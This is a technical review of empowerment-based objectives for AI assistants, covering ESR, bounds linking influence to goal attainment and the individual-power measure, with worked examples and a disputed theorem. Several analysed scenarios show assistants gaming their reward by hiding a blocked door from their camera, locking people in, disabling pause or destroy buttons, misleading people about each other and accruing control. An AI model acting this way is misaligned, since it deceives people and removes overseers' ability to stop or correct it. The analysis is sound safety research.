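Testing with people is feasible in this game. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) recruited 73 people online, and each played one game with each of six AI partners. Some played in the coordination ring, the kitchen where ESR scored 8.4. The median session lasted 34 minutes, and paying participants $11 each cost about $800. Afterwards they rated statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way", which would be useful to ask about an assistant meant to increase people's influence.

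### What the assistant has to see and do

ESR requires knowing which action the person took at every step. This is easy for software that receives keystrokes but hard for a household robot, which would have to recognise actions on camera. If the robot often mistakes one action for another, ESR will underestimate the person's influence.

The person and the assistant must also share the same state. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant that can restrict what it observes may exploit this to earn reward. For example, a robot might turn its camera towards a lamp that the person keeps switching on and off, and away from a door that the robot has blocked. The recordings would show a person whose actions reliably change what happens next, so the robot would earn a high reward even though the person was stuck in the room.

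The third requirement is learning by trial and error with the person. ESR is an *on-policy* method, meaning it learns about the behaviour that produced its recordings. If the assistant has since learned to clear the corridor, old recordings of a blocked corridor no longer show where the person's actions lead. ESR therefore needs fresh experience with the person as the assistant improves. This is easy in simulation, where each training run took 5 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, but a real person would have to live with an assistant that begins by acting more or less at random.

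Garg and colleagues have made progress on a related problem, estimating empowerment from a fixed set of recordings with no further interaction. Their method builds up the discounted probability of being in a state later from single steps. This probability is (1 − γ) times the chance of being there now, plus γ times the same probability calculated from the next state. The method can therefore combine steps from many recordings to predict what would happen under behaviour that none of them shows.

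One study found that earlier empowerment estimators, including a contrastive one, did not work well when adapted to fixed recordings. The study's own method measures an agent's empowerment over its own future to decide where that agent should explore. Using it for assistance would mean learning how a person's influence depends on what the assistant does, from recordings in which the assistant behaved differently.

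### How the person's wants still enter

ESR never estimates a reward, but the person's goals still affect the result through their actions. Myers and colleagues regard this as an advantage over earlier empowerment methods, because the assistant helps people reach the states they are trying to reach rather than every possible state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the related point that a goal can influence events only if the person acts differently for different goals.

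In the corridor, the person steps left half the time because they want the left room on half of the days. The 0.368 nats come from this variation. If the state included a note of which room the person wants today, and the person always stepped towards that room, the note would predict every step. The step would then add no information about the future, so the measured influence would be 0 whether or not the trolley was in the way. Seeing the goal would be ideal for an assistant that pursues it, but it would leave an ESR assistant with nothing to maximise.

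The same effect occurs more weakly if the state records the person's earlier steps, as Myers and colleagues' theory assumes it does. Suppose the person steps towards the wanted room 90% of the time, each room is equally likely to be the one they want, and control is 90/10 as before. The first step carries 0.368 nats. The second carries 0.231 if the first was to the left, and the third carries 0.158 if the first two were, because each step left makes the next more predictable. Although the networks never explicitly infer a goal, they learn to predict the person's steps much as a goal-inferring assistant would, and the reward for helping falls as the person's intention becomes clearer.

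The assistant also cannot tell when a person is glad to give up some influence. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that this is perhaps the main risk of their objective, and give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have far fewer choices of holiday destinations, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them for that reason. The paper's proof that influence supports reward does not cover such a family, because it assumes that people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states.

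## Does giving a person more influence help them get what they want?

ESR rewards an assistant for making a person's actions count, but nothing in its training measures whether the person ends up better off. Besides the game scores in the previous section, the main reason to expect this is a theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Myers and colleagues believe it is the first formal link between empowerment and reward:

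√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is the person's effective empowerment, β is how reliably they choose the better action, and e is about 2.718. J is the discounted reward the person can expect, averaged over all the rewards they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. Myers and colleagues state the result for any positive β, provided γ is close enough to 1, meaning the measure looks far into the future.

Rearranging the formula gives J ≥ e√E/β. For a person with β = 1, an effective empowerment of 0.04 nats would guarantee an average reward of at least 0.54, and 0.09 nats would guarantee at least 0.82. An assistant that raised the person's influence would therefore raise the minimum reward they could expect, without learning what they wanted.

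### The assumptions and the proof

The theorem models the person as Boltzmann-rational and adds two assumptions. Under one of them, *skill coverage*, each possible reward divides a fixed total among the states of the world, and every division is equally likely. Myers and colleagues suggest reading this spread of rewards as uncertainty about one person's goals, a set of skills the person may try out, or a population of people who want different things.

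*Ergodicity* requires every state to have some chance of occurring later, starting from the initial state. The proof then has four steps:

1. The influence of single actions, added up over time, is at most the information that a whole run of actions carries about a state in the far future.
2. As γ approaches 1, the far future no longer depends on what the person does now, except that both depend on what the person wants. The *data-processing inequality* applies to such a chain. It is the rule that information can only be lost when it passes through an intermediate stage, as a photocopy of a photocopy cannot be sharper than the first copy. So the actions carry at most as much information about the far future as about the person's reward, R.
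3. A Boltzmann-rational person choosing between k options, each worth between 0 and 1, has an entropy of at least ln k − (β/e)². Their choice therefore reveals at most (β/e)² nats about R.
4. The last lemma tightens this limit to ((β/e) × the person's expected value)². Joining the steps and taking square roots gives the theorem.

### Two doors that lock

The following check is this report's own calculation, not a published result. A person stands in a corridor with a door on each side, and each door leads to a room they cannot leave. Each door sticks one time in a hundred, in which case the person stays in the corridor and tries again. The world has three states, and all three can occur after the start, so the ergodicity assumption holds. The rewards are spread evenly, as skill coverage requires, and β is 1.

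Someone who tries the left door ends up in the left room about 99.5% of the time. By symmetry the person tries each door equally often, so the choice carries about 0.66 nats about where they will be in the far future:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Effective empowerment, E | 0.66 nats |
| Left side of the theorem, √E | 0.81 |
| Right side if J were 1, the highest possible | 0.37 |
| Right side at the person's actual average reward | 0.14 |

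The left side should be smaller, but it is more than twice as large as the right side can be, so the theorem is false as stated. In this corridor, the inequality holds for a more reliable person, with a β of about 5 or higher, but Myers and colleagues state it for any β. In general, since J cannot exceed 1, the theorem implies that a person with β = 1 never has more than 0.135 nats of effective empowerment in total, yet one permanent choice between two equally likely options provides 0.69 nats.

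Taken literally, the formula for the rewards makes most of them negative, which conflicts with the scale from 0 to 1 that the proof uses. This doesn't affect the result, because J is at most 1 however one reads the formula.

The proof fails at the data-processing step. Myers and colleagues argue from ergodicity that the far future settles into the same pattern whatever the person does now. This would follow if the person could reach every state from every other, but the assumption only requires that they can reach every state from the start. In the corridor, the person's choice of door determines their far future. With β = 1 and rewards this close together, they pick the room they prefer only about 58% of the time, so their choice carries about 0.02 nats of information about what they want but 0.66 nats about their future.

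Requiring a way back from every state would fix this step. But the theorem would then not apply to any choice with permanent effects, such as selling a house or having an operation, where bad help does the most damage.

A small change to the example shows why this matters for an assistant. Suppose that each day the person wants one room or the other with equal probability, and goes there if they can. The assistant decides whether the doors lock behind the person or stay open, and the state records only where the person is. With γ = 0.9 and doors that never stick, the scores are:

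| | Doors lock | Doors stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 0.62 nats | 0.04 nats |
| Days spent in the wanted room | About half | All |

Locking the doors scores about fifteen times higher than leaving them open. ESR compares each action with one later state drawn at random. When the doors stay open, the person's later moves soon override today's, but when the doors lock, today's move decides everything that follows. The theorem doesn't allow for wants that change, as this person's do, but Myers and colleagues give changing preferences as a reason for not inferring rewards.

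### A squared bound that fails and a linear one that holds

The last lemma in the proof also fails, even for a single choice between two options. One option is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. A person with β = 1 picks the good option 73.1% of the time, so their choice reveals 0.693 − 0.582 = 0.111 nats about which option is good. The person's expected value is 0.731, so under the lemma the choice could reveal at most (0.731/e)² = 0.072 nats.

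The entropy bound before it holds in this example, since 0.111 is below (1/e)² = 0.135. The mistake is to multiply 0.135 by the square of a number below 1, which lowers the limit without justification. An intermediate line of the proof uses the person's gain over acting at random instead of their expected value, and gives an even lower limit of 0.007.

The proof also sets too low a limit on the entropy of longer action sequences. It caps the entropy of K actions at ln(K × the number of options), but K free choices have an entropy of K × ln(the number of options). For ten free choices between two options, the cap is 3.00 nats, but the entropy is 6.93 nats.

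A weaker bound does hold, without the square:

I(R; a) ≤ β × (the person's expected value − the expected value of acting at random)

The derivation takes three steps:

1. Fix a reward. The divergence between the person's choices and a random pick equals β times the person's expected value, minus the logarithm of the average of exp(β × value) over the options.
2. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The subtracted logarithm is therefore at least β times the average value of the options. So the divergence is at most β times the gain over acting at random.
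3. Average over rewards. The mutual information between reward and action is never more than the average divergence from any one fixed distribution, and a random pick is such a distribution.

In the choice between 1 and 0, the limit is 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231 nats, and the true figure of 0.111 is below it.

The linear bound still supports part of the idea that influence helps people get what they want. If a person's choice reveals a lot about what they want, they must gain a lot by being able to choose. This holds in any environment and for any distribution of possible rewards, so it doesn't depend on skill coverage. In a series of actions, it applies to each choice in turn.

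But the bound depends on how much an action reveals about the person's wants, whereas ESR maximises how much an action reveals about the future. In the corridor with locking doors, the person gains 0.04 over acting at random, which is consistent with the 0.02 nats that their choice reveals about their wants. The 0.66 nats of influence do not guarantee any minimum gain. Even if a repaired theorem derived a minimum from influence, raising that minimum would not necessarily raise the reward, which may already be far above it.

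Myers and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction or replied to any such criticism. The latest version of their paper, from January 2025, still contains the theorem and the proof. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* restates the theorem with all its assumptions and adds a bonus to J for unpredictable actions. If the bonus counts only the choice of door, the right side of the inequality is at most 0.63 in the corridor example, so the inequality still fails. If the person can also do several pointless things in each room, the bonus grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The inequality then holds, but for a reason unrelated to what the person wants.

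### From attaining goals up to capacity

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues start from the opposite end, with what the person is able to attain. The person has one of N possible goals and keeps it for a fixed number of steps. An observer considers the goals equally likely. No course of events satisfies two goals at once, and no goal is already met at the start. They prove that

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ capacity

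**Lower bound from goal attainment.** *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* measures a person's capability for each goal as the probability that they would reach it if they pursued it. Suppose a person is equally likely to want either of two rooms and reaches the one they pursue 90% of the time. An observer who guesses that they wanted the room they entered is right at least 90% of the time. By *Fano's inequality*, the observer's remaining uncertainty about the goal is at most 0.469 bits, down from 1 bit, so the person's route must reveal at least 0.531 bits about their goal. With four equally likely rooms and the same success rate, the route must reveal at least 1.37 of 2 bits.

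**Goal revelation** is the mutual information between the person's goal and everything that happens. With N possible goals, it cannot exceed log₂ N bits, and it may be much lower, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour and different behaviour can lead to the same events. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, watching the person reveals at most 1 bit about their goal.

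**Realised influence** is how much a person's actual behaviour affects what happens next. It is at least as large as goal revelation because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. People also react to events, which complicates the proof. Suppose someone wants a coin to land heads or tails, watches the toss, and nods if they are pleased. The coin alone reveals nothing about their wish, but the coin and the nod together reveal it completely. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use *directed information*, which measures only the effect of actions on later events and so excludes the nod.

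**Capacity** is empowerment in the original sense. Realised influence, like effective empowerment, can never exceed it.

Realised influence is similar to ESR's effective empowerment, but it covers the person's whole route instead of one later state. If a person chooses between two rooms on three days and is equally likely to want either room each day, open doors give 3 bits and doors that lock give 1, so this measure favours leaving the doors open.

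Realised influence is made up of goal revelation and *goal-blind influence*, which comes from randomness in the person's behaviour. In the corridor where the theorem failed, almost all of the 0.66 nats of realised influence is goal-blind. If the person's goal and what they see determine every action, the goal-blind part is zero and realised influence equals goal revelation. The theorem's error was to treat realised influence and goal revelation as nearly equal for everyone.

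The chain also gives a way to monitor an assistant already in use. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove another floor that allows overlapping goals. It needs only two averages from the logs: how often people achieved the goal they pursued, and how many candidate goals each session satisfied, intended or not. With four candidate goals and an average of one satisfied per session, chance alone would give a 25% success rate. If people succeed 90% of the time, the floor is again 1.37 bits.

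But the floor can be positive even when nobody succeeds. If each session satisfies exactly one goal and it is never the intended one, the floor is still 0.42 bits, because knowing which goal was satisfied rules it out as the intended one. The floor therefore has to be read alongside the success rate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the floor to monitor a system but not to train it, because a system rewarded on its own measurement would corrupt it.

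### A board of useless switches

Each quantity in the chain can be large while the one below it is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this for capacity with an example in which a person stands in a hall with four rooms and a board of seven switches. The person wants to enter one of the rooms, and no goal involves the switches. At each of three steps, they can try a door, flip a switch or wait. The robot can either make the switches work and block the doors, or make the doors work and freeze the switches.

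With working switches, each step has eight distinguishable results, because the person can flip any one of the seven switches or leave them all alone. Three steps give 8³ = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. With working doors, the person can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or never enter one. That gives 13 possible sequences, or 3.70 bits.

| | Switches work | Doors work |
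|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Realised influence of a person who goes straight for their room | 0 | 2 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 | 2 bits |
| Chance of reaching the wanted room | 0% | 100% |

An assistant that maximises capacity would therefore block every room the person might want. The ranking is the same if we count only final states, as Klyubin and colleagues did, with 6 bits for the switches and 2.32 for the doors. Two switches would be enough to outscore the doors here. Adding more switches or steps widens the gap without limit, but the person could still reveal at most 2 bits about their goal.

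This failure affects capacity but not the effective empowerment of a person who always pursues their goal. If the robot has blocked the doors, a person who keeps trying to enter a room has no effect. Their effective empowerment is therefore zero, and an assistant that maximises it would open the doors. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues list ESR among the methods exposed to this problem, but their example supports Myers and colleagues' decision to measure people's actual behaviour.

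The protection is weaker for people who sometimes play with the switches. Suppose the person flips a random switch on one step in five and tries their door on the other four, whether the robot makes the switches or the doors work. Realised influence is then 3.85 bits if the switches work and 2.88 bits if the doors work, so an assistant that maximises it would choose the switches. This is a realistic worry for an assistant that learns from people's behaviour, because people who can't get through any door may well start playing with the switches.

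*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about measuring what people lose. It uses empowerment only as a sanity check, because a loss in bits doesn't show what a person can still attain, judged by their own values.

### Which differences between states count

The switches count toward measured influence only because the designer included them in the state. If the state recorded only which room the person is in, the working switches would give 0 bits and the working doors would still give 3.70. Adding detail to the state can raise measured influence but never lower it, so any detail the person can control may add empty influence.

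The survey *Empowerment* (2013) shows that changing what an agent senses can change which state has the highest empowerment, and suggests using this to steer the agent. For example, a designer who wants the agent to move around could measure its empowerment over its location alone.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the ESR paper, uses this idea to train agents to increase their own empowerment in larger worlds. In a survival game called Crafter, it counts only influence over the agent's inventory. Otherwise an agent could score by gaining precise control over its health, hunger and thirst, for instance by learning a skill that lowers its health. In another task, where a simulated ant kicks a ball around an arena, the paper compares counting all 42 measurements of the ant and the ball with counting only the ball's position. The restriction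 applies only to the score, and the agents still see everything when deciding how to act.

This works when the designer knows what matters. For the person in the hall, someone would have to decide that rooms count and switches don't, which is a judgement about what people value, though a much coarser one than an estimate of θ. The description could also leave out something the person cares about, such as whether the room is heated, and the assistant could then take away their control of it without lowering its score.

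The skill-coverage assumption has the same problem, because it spreads rewards evenly over the recorded states. If the designer records nine positions of a lamp in the right-hand room, the assumption implies that people care, on average, as much about the difference between two lamp positions as about the difference between the two rooms. Two designers who describe the same house differently would therefore make different assumptions about the people who live there.

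### A swapped interface

Goal revelation can also be high when the person never gets what they want. Suppose a person has two buttons, each of which opens a different room 90% of the time and otherwise jams, leaving them in the hall. Someone then swaps the wiring, but the person keeps pressing the button that used to open the room they want.

| | Normal wiring | Swapped wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
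| Realised influence | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Chance of reaching the wanted room | 90% | 0% |
| Floor from attainment | 0.531 bits | 0 |

An observer who knows about the swap can still work out the person's goal just as well, because the person always enters the room they don't want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the observer can do this for any number of goals and any rearrangement of them. A calculation based only on goal revelation, or on anything else that stays the same when the goals are rearranged, cannot guarantee that people attain their goals. Unlike the switchboard failure, this one affects effective empowerment as well as capacity, so measuring people's actual behaviour does not prevent it.

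The example assumes that the person doesn't adapt. A real person would probably notice after a few attempts and start pressing the other button, which would bring their success rate back to 90%. The failure therefore matters most when people get only one attempt, when results take a long time to appear, or when the connection keeps changing. Maximising influence gives an assistant no reason to avoid these situations.

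Reddy and colleagues had already pointed out the one-step version of the problem with their example of a scrambled keyboard. Their remedy, rewarding predictable commands, would miss someone who confidently presses the wrong button. Measuring capability directly avoids the problem because the score falls to zero when the buttons stop doing what the person expects, but it requires a list of goals and a model of the person.

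### How often the measures disagree

These examples are designed to make the measures disagree. To see what happens in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions, each with random probabilities of leading to five possible outcomes. Any of these outcomes could be the person's goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to achieve it.

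The chain held in all 50,000 states. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The same state had the highest capacity and the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments, and the same state had the highest goal revelation and the highest floor in 41.8%. Because the simulated person's goal determined every action, goal revelation here equals realised influence, so 57.8% is also how often original and effective empowerment agree on the best state.

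This agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip suggests, because picking one of 50 states at random would match only 2% of the time. When the measures favoured different states, those states were usually still close in rank. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked above 96% of the others for goal revelation, and the state with the highest goal revelation ranked above 98% for capacity. In random worlds, an assistant that maximised one measure would therefore usually do well on the others.

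There are two reasons not to rely on this result. First, the simulation had no useless switches, because every outcome was a possible goal, and no swaps, because every goal matched its own outcome. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that adding either could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. Second, agreement fell as the worlds grew, and real environments are far larger than those simulated. The average rank correlation between capacity and goal revelation was 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions, and 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

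Some evidence comes from working systems, although it concerns AI agents acting alone, not people receiving help. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* measured the effective empowerment of language models during tasks and compared it with their performance. The rank correlation was 0.39 across 16 combinations of model and website type on WebArena, a collection of simulated websites, and 0.71 across six combinations on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Simpler measures, such as how many different pages an agent visited, mostly did worse. But a correlation of 0.39 from 16 points could easily be chance, and six points are too few to generalize from.

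The exceptions are more informative. On the copy of Reddit, one model scored about as high for influence as much more successful ones because it went to real websites outside the test in 40% of its attempts. It had plenty of control over things unrelated to its task, much like the person with the switchboard. In the retail half of τ-bench, where all the models failed at least 93% of the tasks, the smaller models scored higher because they made many different invalid requests and received a variety of error messages. On the shopping site, the models had enough influence, but they also had to reason about prices, and more influence didn't help with that. The researchers compare this to a salary negotiation, where one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

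## Can an assistant plan for many possible goals without guessing the real one?

An assistant could directly maximise a person's capability, the end of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' chain that has a guarantee. It would need a set of goals the person might have and a model of how they would pursue each one, but no belief about which goal they have now. Heitzig and Potham designed such an objective in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised the theory in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026).

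In the corridor, the robot works out how often the person would reach the left room if they wanted it, then does the same for the right room. It never estimates how likely the person is to want either room.

### From goals to bits

A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in the left room. The person's capability for goal g in state s, written C_g(s), follows three rules:

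- If the goal already holds in s, C_g(s) = 1.
- If the world has ended without the goal being met, C_g(s) = 0.
- Otherwise, C_g(s) = γ × the average of C_g over the possible next states.

Capability for a goal g is the discounted probability that the person reaches g, calculated from the robot's own policy and its model of a person pursuing g. With γ = 0.9, someone who is certain to reach the left room in three steps has a capability of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 for that goal, and someone with a 50% chance of reaching it in three steps has a capability of 0.36.

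The model of the person can include mistakes and habits. Heitzig and Potham suggest a mixture in which the person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise makes a Boltzmann-rational choice.

*Individual power* combines the capabilities into one number:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ

The sum covers every possible goal, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1 that sets how strongly the measure favours reliable success. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. Suppose the possible goals in the corridor example are being in the left room, the right room or the corridor. Ignoring discounting, the person has 0 bits with both doors shut, 1 bit with one open and 1.58 bits with both open.

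### What the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham derive these formulas from axioms, properties they think any such measure should have. They require capability to depend only on how likely each course of events is. It must be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, 1 when the goal is met, and below 1 before that. It must also rise when the next states get better. If two situations share a possible next state with equal probability, that state must not affect which situation ranks higher.

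These axioms imply that capability is F(the average of f(C_g) over next states) for some increasing functions F and f, but they don't determine which ones. For example, f could take the square root, and F could square the result and multiply it by γ. The measure would still satisfy every axiom, but a 50% chance would count as 25% before discounting. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest functions, which they call a pragmatic choice. Capability can be read as a probability because of that choice.

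The axioms for individual power settle more:

| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
| Goals count equally, more capability is always better, unaffected goals don't change a comparison, and unreachable goals add nothing | A function of a sum over goals, with the same treatment of each |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | High capabilities count more than in proportion |
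| Delaying all goals equally doesn't change which state is better | Each term is C_g raised to a power ζ > 1 |
| Power in two unconnected situations adds up | The logarithm |

The value of ζ remains open. Heitzig and Potham favour 2, partly for symmetry. A person who can choose any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits, and a person who gets the same outcome whatever they do has 0. If the outcome is random whatever they do, ζ = 2 gives them −log₂ k bits, the negative of the value for full control.

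The second requirement in the table can lead the robot to rule out a goal without knowing whether the person wants it. Suppose the robot can either give the person a 70% chance of reaching whichever room they want, or make the left room certain and the right room impossible. With ζ = 2, the first option contributes 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 to the sum and the second contributes 1, so the robot gives up the right room. It would keep both rooms available only if the person could reach each one at least about 71% of the time.

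### Comparison with channel capacity

The simplest place to compare individual power with empowerment is a *bandit*, a situation in which a person acts once and an outcome follows. Take two buttons and two rooms, with each room as a goal and a person who always presses the better button. (This comparison leaves out the goal of staying where one is, so power can be negative.)

| Buttons | Capacity | Power, ζ = 1 | Power, ζ = 2 |
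|---|---|---|---|
| Each opens its own room | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each opens its own room 90% of the time, otherwise the other | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Both always open the left room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both open a room at random | 0 | 0 | −1 |

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves that with ζ = 1 and a rational person, power is never below capacity. With a larger ζ, power is never below a version of capacity that subtracts (ζ − 1) times the remaining uncertainty about the outcome once the action is known.

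The relationship no longer holds when people make mistakes. If the buttons work perfectly but the person has β = 1, they press the right one 73% of the time. Capacity is still 1 bit, because it measures the best possible use of the buttons, but power with ζ = 2 falls to 0.10 bits. Most of the behaviour that Heitzig and Potham predict follows from power's sensitivity to mistakes.

### How many options to offer

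Suppose the robot decides how many options to put in a menu, and each option fulfils a different goal. A robot that maximises capacity would add options without limit. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and the right option is worth 1 and the others 0, they pick the right one among k options with probability

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Power is log₂(k × p^ζ), which is greatest at k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). Longer menus cover more goals, but beyond this length the extra mistakes reduce power more than the extra goals increase it.

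Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot would not overwhelm people. That depends heavily on ζ. Take a person with β = 3, who picks the better of two options 95% of the time:

| ζ | Best menu size | Person picks the right option | Chance of reaching each room needed to keep both available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 191 | 10% | 53% |
| 2 | 19 | 53% | 71% |
| 10 | 2 | 95% | 93% |

With the recommended value of 2, the robot would offer this person 19 options, and they would choose wrongly almost half the time. A more reliable person would get a longer menu and still be wrong about half the time, because at the best menu size the probability of a correct choice, p, is roughly 1 − 1/ζ. Raising ζ produces short menus that people can use, but it also makes the robot more willing to sacrifice one room to make the other certain. No single value gives sensible behaviour in both cases, which suggests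 that menu length and this trade-off should not be controlled by the same exponent.

The formula also leaves out the extra time it takes to read a longer menu. Heitzig and Potham let β vary between situations, so a designer could lower it as the menu grows.

### When to ask again

A person's order may be a slip, so the robot may gain by asking them to confirm it. Suppose the person wants either A or B, and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time at each step. The robot commits to acting once it has received the same instruction k times in a row. If the answers differ, the process starts again. With γ = 0.99, the person's capability for the thing they want is:

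| Instructions needed | Capability | Chance of the wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.1% |

The best choice is an order plus one confirmation. A third round would almost eliminate errors, but the delay would outweigh the gain in accuracy. The best number of confirmations at first rises with the person's error rate, but then falls because an unreliable person often fails to confirm a correct order.

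The exact number depends on the details of the calculation. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 calculation, which didn't discount the final round, gave three instructions. These calculations also assume that the robot values only the person's present power. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to ask more often if it also valued the person's later power, because a person who has not yet confirmed an irreversible action still has the choice.

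Heitzig and Potham make the robot choose better actions more often, rather than always choosing the best one, in case their measure omits something important about power. With the setting from their simulation, the robot would pick two instructions only slightly more often than three.

### Making promises

People can plan better if they know how a machine will respond. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with a robot that can perform task A or task B and a person who wants one of them. The robot can do one of the tasks immediately, label two buttons "A" and "B" and commit to obeying them, or leave the buttons unlabelled and respond to them according to a private plan.

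If the buttons have no labels, the person can only guess. They get what they want half the time, which gives a power of log₂(2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit. If the robot performs A immediately, the power is 0 bits. Labelled buttons give more than 0 bits if the person would press the right one more than 71% of the time, so the robot labels them in that case. If the person is less reliable, the robot scores higher by doing one of the tasks without asking.

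The 2025 model creates the incentive to commit by assuming that the person expects the worst action the robot has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say this assumption is not meant to be realistic. The 2026 version assumes only that the person thinks any action the robot hasn't ruled out is possible. In that version, if the person is perfectly rational and doesn't care about commitments for their own sake, a robot that always takes the best action provably can do no better than promise to do what it would have done anyway.

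A robot cannot explain a complicated policy in full, so it may have to offer the person a few buttons, each promising one behaviour. It would then do best to sort the person's possible goals into groups and give each button the behaviour that serves one group well. The robot in the knocking game faces the same problem when it chooses which doors each number of knocks should open.

Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to follow social norms. For example, if most drivers expect others to keep to the right, a robot that keeps to the right avoids collisions that would limit what people can do, wherever they are going.

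### Pause and destroy buttons

The robot treats a button that controls it as one more thing the person can do. Suppose a person can attain the equivalent of 100 goals while the robot is running and 90 while it is not. A working pause button adds one goal, and a working destroy button adds another. The robot expects the person to keep it paused for a fraction p of the time, and to destroy it with probability q at each step if they can.

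With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot leaves the pause button working if p is below about 9%. The button adds one goal at every step, but the person loses the robot's help, worth ten goals, during each pause. Destroying the robot removes that help permanently. If p is 1%, the robot leaves the destroy button working only if q is below about 0.08%. Heitzig and Potham conclude that in most cases the robot would let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it.

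The result is less reassuring when people depend on the robot. If the person could attain only 10 goals without it, the robot would disable the pause button once it expected to be paused for more than about one step in 800. For a person with 100 goals and a 1% chance of using each button, the 2026 formulas imply that the robot would disable both buttons if the person could attain fewer than about 49 goals without it. The 2025 paper put that threshold at about one goal, which made this behavior look rare.

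In the off-switch game, the robot does not disable its switch because a rational person would press it only if the robot's plan were bad. Here the robot learns nothing from a press, so the person who most often has a reason to pause the robot is also the most likely to find the switch disabled.

Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it might break down, or even start working to reduce people's power, so that it has a reason not to let people become too dependent on it. They don't calculate how much this would change its treatment of the buttons.

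The same concern for future power can make the robot paternalistic. In another 2025 example, the robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. The person can attain 100 goals while awake but only one in a coma. The robot would hand over the pill only if the chance of the person taking it were below about one in a million per step.

### The simulation

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in one small grid world. A locked door separated a simulated person from a green square they wanted to reach, and only the robot could fetch the key and open the door. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal and did not know that the person wanted to reach the green one.

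The program first learned how a person heading for each square would move, assuming some mistakes. It then trained the robot by trial and error, rewarding it according to the person's power, as calculated from these models. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

The experiment shows that the formulas can produce a useful sequence of actions with no reward for the person's actual goal. It doesn't show that capability works better than other measures, because it compared no other methods. Franzmeyer and colleagues' discrete choice would also reward unlocking the door, since that increases the number of squares the person can reach. The experiment did not involve menus, confirmations, promises or buttons, so the behaviour described above remains a prediction from very small models. The 2026 paper adds theory but no experiments, and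 calls for tests in large environments with real people.

### Where the goals come from

The capability measure avoids the switchboard problem only if the list of goals leaves out the switches. Suppose the only goals are to be in the hall or in one of the four rooms. Working switches then give the person 0 bits and working doors give 2.32 bits, so the robot makes the doors work.

Someone has to write the list of possible goals, and Heitzig and Potham hope to derive it from what language models have learned about human goals in general, which would not require data about the particular person. They acknowledge that the list could distort the result, because some goals come in many more variations than others. The goals divided most finely would count the most, as with the lamp positions under the skill-coverage assumption.

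They also consider treating every possible state as a goal, which would remove the need for a list of goals and speed up the calculation. But each arrangement of the switches in the hall would then count as a goal, so the robot would block the doors, as a robot that maximises capacity would.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising capability can game the choice of goals. They do not claim any of the measures they compare is a safe objective on its own. They note that their guarantee applies to the modelled person, and to the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

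### The designers' own worries

**Manipulating beliefs.** Heitzig and Potham give an example in which the robot does better by misleading people. Two people each choose whether to cooperate, and each has one goal. Their chances of success are:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3/4 each | First 1/3, second 1 |
| First defects | First 1, second 1/3 | 1/6 each |

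Each person can cooperate or defect, and does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. If their beliefs about each other are correct, one of them succeeds for certain and the other has a one-in-three chance. The robot scores higher by convincing each that the other will defect, because both then cooperate and each succeeds three times in four. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing any gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. They also say it is unclear whether such manipulation is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's total power. But the measure counts only what people can attain, so it gives no weight to their interest in not being deceived.

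A robot that aims to increase a person's power can gain power itself by accident. Suppose it opens a series of boxes of switches that each control some part of the world, and in every box only the robot can read most of the labels. The robot hands over the switches the person can use and opens the next box, because handing over the rest would take time without adding to the person's power. It soon controls more of the world than the person does. If it must flip its own switches to unlock the next box, it will do that too. Heitzig and Potham compare this to a research robot whose findings are partly beyond human understanding.

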